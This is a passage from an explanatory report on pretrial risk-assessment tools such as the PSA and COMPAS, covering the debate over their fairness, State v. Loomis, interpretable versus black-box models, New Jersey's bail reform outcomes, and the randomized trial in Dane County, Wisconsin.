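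### The academics' statement of 2019

In the summer of 2019, academics argued in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019) that these tools have problems no technical fix can solve. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research center at Harvard, counted 27 signatories. One was Cathy O'Neil, whom the foundation had put on its expert board a year earlier.

The statement made four main criticisms:

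- The tools measure the wrong things. The law is concerned with flight and serious harm, but the data record missed hearings and arrests of any kind.
- Violence is too rare to predict. In the PSA's development data, 92 percent of people with the flag had no violent arrest, by the statement's count, and neither did 98 percent of the others.
- Predictions about individuals are so uncertain that a person's risk of violence might lie anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, which makes it impossible to tell people apart.
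- Criminal records are racially distorted, so the predictions are too.

Three of the signatories also wrote in the *New York Times* that the tools offered "more magical thinking than helpful forecasting" about violence.

Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that the tools estimate relative risk, so they can identify which defendants are more likely to fail than others, even if none is likely to fail. They also pointed out that the PSA gives separate scores for missed court dates and new crimes. Like other defenders of the score, they added that judges without a tool would rely on the same criminal records.

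The reply is strongest on the third criticism. Kentucky had roughly 11,000 flagged cases, enough to estimate their 3 percent rate of violent arrests quite precisely. Researchers can show that the group's rate is three times everyone else's even though nobody knows which of its members will be arrested.

Desmarais and colleagues' reply is weaker on the use of arrests, which they called a problem with how researchers study the tools rather than with the tools themselves. But the PSA's designers also used new arrests to choose its factors and points, so a better validation study would not remove the problem. Separating the two scores also does not fully answer the first criticism, because a defendant who forgets a hearing still counts the same as one who flees the state.

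On violence, the two sides mostly agree about the numbers but disagree about what a court should do with them. Relative risk is useful for deciding who should get a limited number of monitoring appointments. To detain someone, however, a New Jersey judge must find clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. A flag that raises the estimated chance of a violent arrest from 2.4 to 7.2 percent is weak support for that finding. The statement also cites an experiment in which people guessed that offenders labeled "moderate-high" would reoffend at more than twice the true rate, so a judge who sees only "yes" may well think the risk is much higher than it is.

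The Pretrial Justice Institute objected to risk assessment tools in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), and Desmarais, Monahan and Austin defended them in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2022). Higher AUCs would not settle this dispute, because many opponents object to jailing people for what they might do, however accurate the prediction.

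## Simple formulas against secret and machine-learned models

New Jersey has already chosen to use a risk score, so a more accurate one would still matter. The PSA's AUCs are mostly around 0.65. If a more complex model could do much better, the state would be making extra mistakes about whom to jail in order to keep a readable formula.

Researchers and lawyers often use the PSA as their example of an open tool, partly because the foundation published its formula in 2016, the year a news investigation and a court case made a secret tool called COMPAS notorious. The PSA is also easy to study. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) listed 14 risk tools. Only the PSA needed nothing beyond age and criminal history, so it was the only one the researchers could calculate from court records. *Extracting Interpretable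 Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a paper on simplifying machine-learned models, prints the PSA's points as an example of a readable score already in use.

People who contrast the PSA with other models often confuse two kinds of opacity. COMPAS is proprietary, meaning a company keeps its formula secret, however simple it may be. Publishing the formula would solve that problem. Publication would help much less with a black-box model, which is too complex for a person to follow even when all of it is public.

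### COMPAS and the ProPublica analysis

COMPAS is a set of risk scores from Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk tools, describes the COMPAS questionnaire, which has 137 items, including questions about whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Only some of the answers go into the risk scores, which run from 1 to 10, with 8 or above counted as high. In 2016 the company told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, that the formula included education and employment, but it would not share the calculations.

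ProPublica reporters Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) tested COMPAS from the outside in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. Privacy International notes in *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* that the overall error rate was about the same for both races.

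Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the dispute prompted proofs that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict. The racial gap in errors was real but did not show that COMPAS used race. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model based only on age produced a similar gap.

Secrecy made it harder to find out which factors COMPAS used. ProPublica's reporters fitted their own statistical model to the scores and found that race still helped explain them after accounting for age and criminal history. Wang and colleagues reply that a model fitted from outside can depend on race even if the real formula does not, for example because it assumes the wrong relationship between age and the score. That criticism is sound, but Wang and colleagues were also guessing at a formula they could not read. The PSA's formula is public, so people who suspect racial bias can directly examine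 whether its nine factors act as proxies for race.

### *State v. Loomis*

Two months after the ProPublica articles, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could use a secret score at sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included high COMPAS scores and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, in ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

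Loomis argued that the secret formula kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that a prediction about a group denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly considered gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It answered the secrecy argument by reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and dispute the resulting scores. This is a weak reply because his complaint was about the weights. A defendant who confirms that the report correctly lists 12 earlier arrests still doesn't know how much lower his score would be with three.

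The court's stronger reason was that the score had not decided the case. The trial judge had given other grounds for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The court also ruled that no judge may treat a score as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and it required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry four warnings:

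- The company has used its ownership of COMPAS to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has finished validating it in Wisconsin.
- Some studies raise the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Courts must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The warning about secrecy does not apply to the PSA, but the other three problems can affect even a published formula. *Loomis* also does not settle what a defendant can demand at a bail hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Loomis challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing, and its ruling does not bind New Jersey.

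### How boosted trees work

The machine-learned models in bail research are often boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Boosting adds many small trees together, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

Suppose a county has four equally large groups of defendants, and the "actual" column below shows the share of each group that misses court. The computer first predicts the average, 22.5 percent, for everyone. It then builds a tree with one question, whether the defendant has missed a hearing before. The tree subtracts 12.5 points for "no" and adds 12.5 for "yes."

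| Group | Actual | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no missed hearing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Young, no missed hearing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Older, missed hearing | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Young, missed hearing | 50% | 35% | 50% |

The predictions are now right for people who haven't missed a hearing but 15 points off for those who have. The second tree therefore splits people by whether they have missed a hearing and then by age. Among those who have missed one, it subtracts 15 points for older people and adds 15 for young people.

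In a points table, a missed hearing normally adds the same number of points whatever the defendant's age. Designers can add a row for a combination, as the PSA's designers did for young people with a violent charge. But they have to think of each combination themselves, whereas boosting finds them automatically.

Real models are much larger. For Kentucky, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 150 trees, each up to six questions deep and correcting only a tenth of the remaining error. Six yes-or-no questions can lead to 64 endings, so the whole model could contain 9,600 numbers. A court could publish them all, and a lawyer could change one fact and rerun the program to see how the score moved. But nobody could read the numbers and explain why a missed hearing counted more against one client than another, or spot a rule that made no sense.

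### The New York City simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for machine learning in bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used records of 758,027 New York City defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whose release a judge had to decide. They trained boosted trees on the released defendants, using the current charge, criminal record and age but not race or gender, and tested the predictions on cases left out of the training data.

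The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing the people with the highest predicted risk. The policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider the risk of flight and not danger to the public.

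These results are simulated because no judge followed the algorithm. The researchers also faced the selective labels problem, which they addressed partly by comparing judges. New York assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people a lenient judge had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the algorithm choose more of them to jail until the release rate matched a strict judge's. A smaller share of the remaining defendants missed court than of those the strict judge had released. For the full simulation, the researchers also had to use the records of similar released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

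Even if those estimates are right, the simulated improvement depends on judges following the algorithm's recommendations. The simulation also compares the algorithm with judges, not with a points table, so a large improvement is evidence for using some formula but doesn't show that the formula has to be complex.

### A two-factor rule against a 64-factor model

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, tested how much COMPAS gained from its long questionnaire. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also built a model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions, and it was right about 67 percent of the time.

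This reflected poorly on COMPAS, but it is a low standard for a simple formula to meet. In Wang and colleagues' sample from the same county, 45.5 percent of people faced a new charge within two years, so a model that predicted no new charge for anyone would be right 54.5 percent of the time.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* offers a harder test. Its data cover 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city's prosecutor between 2010 and 2015. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 64 facts about each case. They compared it with this table, in which higher totals mean a greater chance of missing court:

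| Age | Points | Earlier missed hearings | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Under a rule that releases everyone with 10 points or fewer, the 22-year-old from the earlier sections, who missed one hearing last year, would have 12 points and face bail. At 26, with the same record, he would have 10 and be released. His score falls in several steps as he ages, rather than all at once at 23, as in the PSA.

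Judges had released 69 percent of defendants without bail. The researchers estimated that this rule would release 84 percent, while the share missing court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. Rules based on the random forest did almost exactly as well. The gain came from treating defendants consistently, since judges had released young defendants with four or more missed hearings about as often as older defendants with one.

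These are also estimates, since nobody observed how the extra defendants would behave. The researchers tested the estimates by assuming that a hidden factor doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimated rates typically changed by only half a percentage point.

Simplicity is not free everywhere. On 22 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields, random forests had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for points tables with at most five factors. The researchers explain the usually modest loss by treating simplification as random noise in the scores. If $A$ is the full model's AUC and the scores follow bell curves, then:

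$$\text{AUC of the simple rule} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and $\gamma$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores among people with the same outcome. If $A$ is 0.70 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the simple rule's AUC is 0.68. If the two variances are equal, the AUC falls to 0.64. A designer can therefore simplify a score a little with almost no loss in AUC, but simplifying it further lowers the AUC more.

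### The PSA against newer models

Wang and colleagues compared the PSA directly with other models. They used about 250,000 records from Kentucky and 1,954 from Broward County. In Kentucky they predicted whether a person would face a new charge that led to a conviction within six months or two years, and in Broward they counted any new charge.

They included two quite different kinds of readable model. RiskSLIM searches for the best small points table. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) draws a separate chart for each fact, and for a few pairs of facts, then adds up the charts' values. The table gives some of the AUCs.

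| Model | Kentucky, any offense, 6 months | Kentucky, any offense, 2 years | Kentucky, violent offense, 2 years | Broward, any offense, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.655 |
| Random forest | 0.779 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.658 |
| EBM | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.777 | 0.664 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.737 | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.624 |
| PSA | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.605 |
| COMPAS | – | – | – | 0.631 |

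Wang and colleagues concluded that the best readable models performed about as well as the best black boxes. This is true of the EBM, but not of the short points tables. Over six months, the window closest to a pretrial period, black-box boosted trees beat the PSA by 0.067 in Kentucky. A points table fitted to Kentucky closed less than a third of that gap, while the EBM closed all but 0.012 of it.

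The best-performing readable models are more complicated than the PSA. An EBM can have a chart for every fact in the data. Another readable model, with an AUC of 0.748 for any offense over two years, fits in one table but has 28 decimal weights. Adding those by hand in a courtroom would be tedious, but a lawyer could still see what each fact contributed. Since software already calculates the PSA, the score doesn't have to be easy to add by hand. New Jersey could use a longer table, with more age groups and finer counts of past convictions, and still let defendants check it.

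The comparison is somewhat unfair to the PSA, because the researchers trained the newer models for the same place and outcome used in the test. But RiskSLIM's table for predicting any offense in Kentucky over two years has only three rows, and it performed about as well as the PSA. A defendant gets one point for having at least two earlier arrests that led to convictions, another for at least three, and a third for at least five. The estimated chance of a new conviction is 12 percent with no points, 27 percent with one, 50 percent with two and 73 percent with three.

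A higher AUC also does not guarantee sensible probabilities. For violent offenses in Kentucky, the EBM's calibration was irregular, while RiskSLIM's predicted and actual rates rose together and were similar across races.

Moving a model to another place reduced its accuracy more than making it readable did. Black-box and similar models trained in Kentucky lost 0.035 to 0.060 in AUC when the researchers used them to predict any offense over two years in Broward, and models trained in Broward lost even more in Kentucky. Refitting the PSA's points to New Jersey's own records might therefore help the state more than switching to a black box. Arnold Ventures partly funded this study.

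### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Those comparisons are several years old, and machine learning has changed a great deal since, but recent studies still find modest accuracy when a model has only the usual facts about a person. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), the best AUC among standard models on a recidivism dataset was 0.656. TabPFN, a newer model pretrained to handle tables of data, reached 0.641. At its default cutoff, it predicted that nobody would reoffend, which was right 70 percent of the time.

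Language models have not clearly done better. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) tested several on the Broward data and found that, on their own, they were no better than people or COMPAS. Adding COMPAS scores or human predictions to the prompt improved their predictions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model to predict recidivism among sentenced defendants, but the model's predictions added nothing to the facts already in the data. However, those facts weren't very predictive either, so the model had little useful information.

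*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used language models to measure features of messages that people in a low-security correctional facility had written to each other, and these measures helped predict who would reoffend. There was little other data, so the messages added information that was not available elsewhere.

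Current language models are much stronger than those of 2024 and might predict more accurately from the same records. But a model can't recover facts that court records leave out, such as whether someone has just lost a job or can get a ride to the courthouse. Larger gains in accuracy would probably require new information, such as messages or interviews, which would bring back the privacy and fairness problems that the PSA's designers avoided.

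More complex models don't always predict better, even when they have detailed text to learn from. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to forecast the next event in a criminal case from clerks' notes and other data. An older, simpler kind of neural network did just as well, although a person could not follow how either one made its forecasts.

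A court might instead ask a language model to build the score. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested this in child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past decisions affect the outcomes in the data much as jailing does in bail data. Without guidance, five of the newest models wrote code that dealt with this problem in only 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of healthcare responses. With full instructions, nearly all the code was correct. One standard solution is to train only on people who received the decision of interest, as the PSA's designers did. A readable formula would not reveal a failure to do this, because a table of points does not show which cases the designers used.

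### The argument over readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and one of Wang's co-authors, made the best-known argument against black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Some developers keep a complex model and add a simpler one to explain its results. Rudin objects that the explanation can be wrong about what the complex model does. Wang and colleagues cite ProPublica's outside model of COMPAS as an example. They prefer a model whose actual calculations people can read.

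This argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin and two colleagues found in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) that many methods predicted recidivism equally well. A law article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), cites recent computer science research for the broader claim that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. If so, a court that picks an opaque one loses transparency without gaining accuracy.

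Wang and colleagues add that points help judges consider facts missing from the database. A judge who sees that past drug arrests added four points could mentally subtract three for a defendant who has since completed treatment. That is easier than adjusting an unexplained probability, but the judge would be choosing the number three without data to support it.

The case for a more accurate black box is that even small improvements can affect many people. If a better ranking let New Jersey judges detain 5 percent fewer people than in 2022 with no more crime, about 350 people a year would go home instead of to jail. They might reasonably prefer release to a formula they can read. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct,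 so their predictions could be improved.

The bail evidence suggests that most of the improvement over judges' decisions comes from using any consistent formula, and that readable models can capture most of the rest. In Kentucky and Broward, black-box models did not beat good local readable models by a wide margin, and the case for them would be much stronger if they had.

Unaided judges are not transparent either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a bail experiment in which a two-factor rule best explained 75.5 percent of participants' decisions. Judges may therefore rely on formulas as crude as a points table without publishing them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) still gives a reason to keep some discretion, since morally relevant facts may be missing from an algorithm's training data.

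A different objection to the PSA is that its clear formula can make a debatable policy look like a technical result. The points estimate the chance of a new charge, but they can't establish that an NCA score of 6 justifies jail. New Jersey's officials decided that when they wrote the DMF. The state Supreme Court confused the estimate with the policy choice in Travis's case. Zhang and Coston similarly warn that a predictive model can estimate the right thing and still be wrong to use.

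A secret or machine-learned model would have the same problem, because someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention. Open rules at least let people find that decision and challenge it, as both prosecutors and defendants in New Jersey have done. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that people who trust the arithmetic also accept the policy.

### Changing the PSA's rules safely

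Courts can also use new statistical methods to improve a readable score without replacing it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, looked for better versions of the PSA's rules in Dane County, Wisconsin. They kept the whole-number points and cutoff, and accepted a change only if the data gave good reason to think it would not make things worse.

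The PSA always treats the same facts in the same way, which makes the score easy to check but hard to learn from. Everyone with four raw points gets the violence flag, so there are no records of what happens when such a person comes before a judge without the flag.

Suppose a court wants to raise the cutoff from four points to five. Among people with three points, who have no flag, 8 percent face a new violent charge. If researchers assume that one more point changes this rate by at most three percentage points, the rate for people with four points and no flag would be between 5 and 11 percent. The method assumes the worst case for the new rule, which is 11 percent, and keeps the old cutoff unless the benefit of flagging fewer people still outweighs the harm from new violence.

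Researchers in Dane County provided extra evidence by randomly deciding whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 first-arrest cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that whether to change the violence score depended on values as well as data. If society gives fairly little weight to preventing a new violent offense, compared with avoiding wrongly flagging someone, the score could safely classify more people as lower risk. If society gives it a lot of weight, the method keeps the existing points.

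They also tried to improve the rule that recommended cash bail for anyone with an FTA or NCA score of 5 or 6. The data were too noisy to support a change, so the method left the rule unchanged. One county can provide only limited evidence, and just 109 of the cases had led to new violent criminal activity. Imai and colleagues have since used a related approach to assess and improve the PSA with data from the Utah trial.

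New Jersey has far more cases than Dane County, but its judges routinely receive the PSA for defendants on warrants. The state therefore has no randomly chosen group of cases that judges decided without it. Researchers could still use the method there, but they would need stronger assumptions about what would happen under a different rule.

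## What happened when judges used the scores

New Jersey's jails held far fewer people after the 2017 reform, but the state introduced the PSA alongside several other changes, so it is impossible to tell from its figures how much of the drop came from the score. Researchers in Wisconsin and Utah were better able to isolate the PSA's effect by randomly choosing which decisions judges made with a PSA. In both places the PSA changed some decisions but had no clear effect on new arrests.

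### The first year in New Jersey

The research organization MDRC evaluated the reform with money from Arnold Ventures. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) used records of about 1.8 million arrests from 2009 through 2017. They projected trends up to June 2016 forward to predict 2017 outcomes without the reform, then compared the prediction with what happened. This method, an interrupted time series, avoids crediting the reform with a decline that was already under way, but it can give a wrong estimate if something else changed at the same time.

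The researchers left the second half of 2016 out of the trend because some counties were already testing parts of the reform and staff across the state were training for it. Arrests for minor offenses and the share of defendants with warrants began to fall in those months, before police and judges in most counties had PSA scores. The preparations probably explain part of this early decline. Newark had also agreed with the US Justice Department to cut back on stop-and-frisk, but the results were similar without Essex County, which includes Newark.

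By July 2017 police were making 12.5 percent fewer arrests than predicted. The drop was in arrests for disorderly persons offenses, especially public-order offenses such as loitering, for which arrests were 57 percent below the prediction. Arrests for indictable offenses did not change significantly, so Anderson and colleagues used them to study what happened after arrest. The table gives their results for July 2017.

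| Defendants with indictable charges | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Received a complaint-warrant | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Went to jail at all | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Spent at least 3 days in jail | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Spent at least 10 days in jail | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Spent at least 30 days in jail | 13.1% | 8.5% |

Slightly more people went to jail, because defendants with a warrant could no longer pay bail at the police station and go home. But they got out sooner. The average time between entering jail and the first appearance fell from 5.7 days to 1.2 days.

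Some of the improvement faded within the year. The share of defendants with warrants rose back toward its old level after May 2017, when the attorney general lowered the PSA score at which police should seek one. By December the reduction in jail stays of three days or more was no longer statistically significant, though the reductions in longer stays lasted.

Money bail nearly disappeared. Judges set it as a first condition of release only three times in 2017. Anderson and colleagues also report that 7.3 percent of defendants were detained, two-thirds below the predicted 21.9 percent. This comparison overstates the reform's effect. The 21.9 percent are people who would not have posted bail by their first appearance, and some of them would have paid later. The 7.3 percent are mostly people whom a judge had ordered to stay in jail, with no option to pay for release. The fall of about a third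 in stays of 30 days or more is a fairer measure.

### Jail counts, court dates and new charges since then

The New Jersey courts have repeated the 2012 jail count every October since 2018. They put the 2012 total at 15,006, higher than VanNostrand's 13,003, probably because their figure includes the two counties missing from her study.

| October | People in jail | Share with bail of $2,500 or less |
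|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15,006 | 12% |
| 2018 | 8,482 | 4.6% |
| 2019 | 7,937 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 9,340 | 1.2% or less |

The 2012 count was taken more than four years before the reform, so some of the fall may have come before the PSA. WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* reports a 44 percent drop between the end of 2015 and 2018, but that period also begins too early, a year before the PSA took effect statewide.

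The jail population rose again during the pandemic, when courts stopped holding jury trials and detained defendants had to wait longer. It peaked in 2022, still 38 percent below the 2012 count. According to New Jersey Courts, people held on bail of $2,500 or less never made up more than 1.2 percent of the jail population from 2020 through 2024. In 2019, most of these cases were in municipal courts and outside the reform. Of the 51 people with low bail in Superior Court, 49 had first gone home without paying and owed bail only because they later missed court.

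Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents the bail industry, was not persuaded. He told WHYY that a fifth of defendants were now in preventive detention and asked, "Are those poor people? We don't know." His group had an obvious interest in the answer, but the question was fair because the state has published little about defendants' incomes.

Defendants kept coming to court without bail. They attended 89.4 percent of their court dates in cases from 2017 and 89.9 percent in cases from 2018. The New Jersey Judiciary described these rates as largely the same as under the old system. The rate passed 97 percent in 2020, helped by remote hearings, and stayed above 90 percent through 2023.

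In the first three years, 13.7 to 13.8 percent of released defendants faced a new indictable charge before their case ended or the follow-up period ran out. The rate rose above 20 percent for defendants arrested in 2020, 2021 and 2022, then fell to 17.6 percent for those arrested in 2023.

New Jersey Courts attribute the rise in the rate of new charges partly to slower cases, which give defendants more time to be charged again. Of the cases that began in 2017, 78.2 percent ended within the follow-up period of up to 22 months, compared with 46.9 percent of those from 2023. But slower cases cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate fell for cases from 2023 even though fewer of them ended within that period than of those from any earlier year. Expungements probably also pushed up the later rates.

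Serious new charges remained rare. About 1.5 percent of defendants released in 2021 and 2022, and 1 percent in 2023, faced a new charge for a gun offense under the Graves Act or for one of the serious crimes covered by the No Early Release Act. Jahn, Simes and Jay (2024), in *Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey's Cash Bail Reform*, looked at shootings instead of charges and found no change in fatal or nonfatal gun violence after the reform. This is evidence against the fear that jailing fewer people would lead to more shootings. It doesn't show whether prosecutors were right about particular gun defendants, because their crimes could be too few to change the statewide rate.

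### Fewer Black people in jail, but not a smaller share

Black defendants made up about 54 percent of the jail population in 2012, 2018 and 2019. Their share rose to 60 percent in 2021 and then fell each year, to 55.9 percent in 2024. Black residents were 15.2 percent of the state's population in 2020.

The jail population shrank enough that the number of Black people in jail on a given day fell from about 8,100 in 2012 to about 5,500 in 2022, even though their share of the population rose from 54 percent to 58.8 percent.

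Much of the racial disparity arises before a judge decides whether to release a defendant. In 2018, 38 percent of Black defendants received a warrant instead of a summons, compared with 27 percent of white defendants. From 2020 to 2023, Black defendants received about 44 to 45 percent of all complaints but 52 to 54 percent of warrants.

The reform may even have widened this gap at first. Anderson and colleagues found that 47.9 percent of people with warrants in 2017 were Black, compared with a predicted 42.9 percent. Police had begun to consult a score based mostly on criminal history, which would tend to widen the gap. But they also had new charging rules and more supervision, so the PSA is only one possible cause.

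In MDRC's 2024 study *Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness*, Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues found that both Black and white people benefited from the reform, with more summonses and faster releases. But where the racial gap had been large before the reform, it did not shrink meaningfully. The largest gaps were in arrests and first jail bookings. Former defendants told the researchers that ending money bail had made the system fairer, but they also wanted more transparency and more attention to each person's circumstances.

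### Why New Jersey cannot isolate the score

New Jersey introduced the PSA and the DMF when it nearly ended money bail, allowed detention without bail, began monitoring released defendants and set deadlines for trials. Public defenders also began to represent everyone at the first appearance. Any of these changes could shorten jail stays. To measure the PSA's own effect, researchers would need to compare New Jersey with a similar place that made all the other changes but didn't use the score.

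The mix of defendants offers the best hint that the score mattered. Anderson and colleagues calculated PSA scores for people arrested before and after the reform. They predicted that 33.5 percent of people with warrants in 2017 would have an FTA or NCA score of 5 or 6, but the actual share was 48.4 percent. Police were evidently reserving warrants for higher-scoring people, as the reform intended. But the extra paperwork and review could have had a similar effect by discouraging officers from seeking warrants in minor cases.

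For defendants with warrants and indictable charges, the result of the first appearance matched the DMF recommendation in 63 percent of cases, was stricter in 24 percent and was more lenient in 13 percent. A match is not evidence that the recommendation influenced the decision, because judges and prosecutors might have done the same thing in many of those cases without it.

The package also keeps changing while the PSA's points stay the same. Newsroom America's *New Jersey Governor Sherrill Signs Four Bills Into Law* (2026) reports that a law signed on November 20, 2026, allows pretrial detention for people accused of violating protective orders under the Victim's Assistance and Survivor Protection Act. These orders are similar to domestic violence restraining orders but cover victims outside domestic relationships. The law lets judges detain these defendants without any change in the score.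 If detentions rise in 2027, researchers will have to consider this law as another possible cause.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, had the comparison group that New Jersey lacks. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff there calculated a PSA for every eligible case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Clerks assigned the numbers in order and prosecutors could not see which was next, so nobody could steer a case into either group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

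The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the local term for release on recognizance. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's record, job or family. The trial therefore tested what the PSA added to the information judges normally have.

The percentages below come from the published counts for the 1,891 first-arrest cases in the trial's first year.

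| | No PSA | PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. There were tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-scoring men, and so widened an existing gap between the sexes. The effect on women is based on very few cases. Among nonwhite women, 64 of 81 received a signature bond without the PSA and 67 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women hardly changed.

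In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, finding that judges responded modestly to the PSA. Among defendants with an NCA score of 5, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Judges tended to treat defendants with low scores more leniently when they saw the scores, so the changes largely canceled out in the overall figures.

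These shifts neither improved nor worsened any of the outcomes the trial measured. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, new violence, days in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The second is that bail itself had little effect on defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on whether the judge set bail.

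The second explanation could account for the result even if the PSA had predicted well. The judges changed their decision for about 13 of every 100 defendants with an NCA score of 5. If 5 percent of those 13 people respond to bail, the number of failures changes by:

$$0.13 \times 0.05 = 0.0065$$

That is fewer than one defendant in 100, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. A better formula would not have helped much, because the bail decision it informed had so little effect on what defendants did.

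New Jersey's judges make different choices from those in Dane County. They can order detention, which keeps a defendant from missing court or committing crimes outside jail while it lasts, and monitoring, which may not have the same effect as cash bail. So although the Dane County trial shows that accuracy alone is weak evidence of a benefit, it does not show that the PSA is useless in New Jersey.

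Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a Dane County memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the study's final results.

### Whether the score decides better than the judge

In a separate analysis of the first-year cases, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the PSA made judges' decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as a mistake if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court, or set cash bail for someone who would have come to court without it. Only the first kind of mistake is visible in the records, which is the selective labels problem again.

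Random assignment solves this problem. Let $q$ be the share of all defendants who would come to court on a signature bond. Nobody knows $q$, but it should be about the same in both groups. Let $g$ be the share who received a signature bond and came to court, and $b$ the share who received one and missed court. The hidden mistakes are then $q - g$, and the total is:

$$\text{Error rate} = b + q - g$$

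Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes the unknown $q$:

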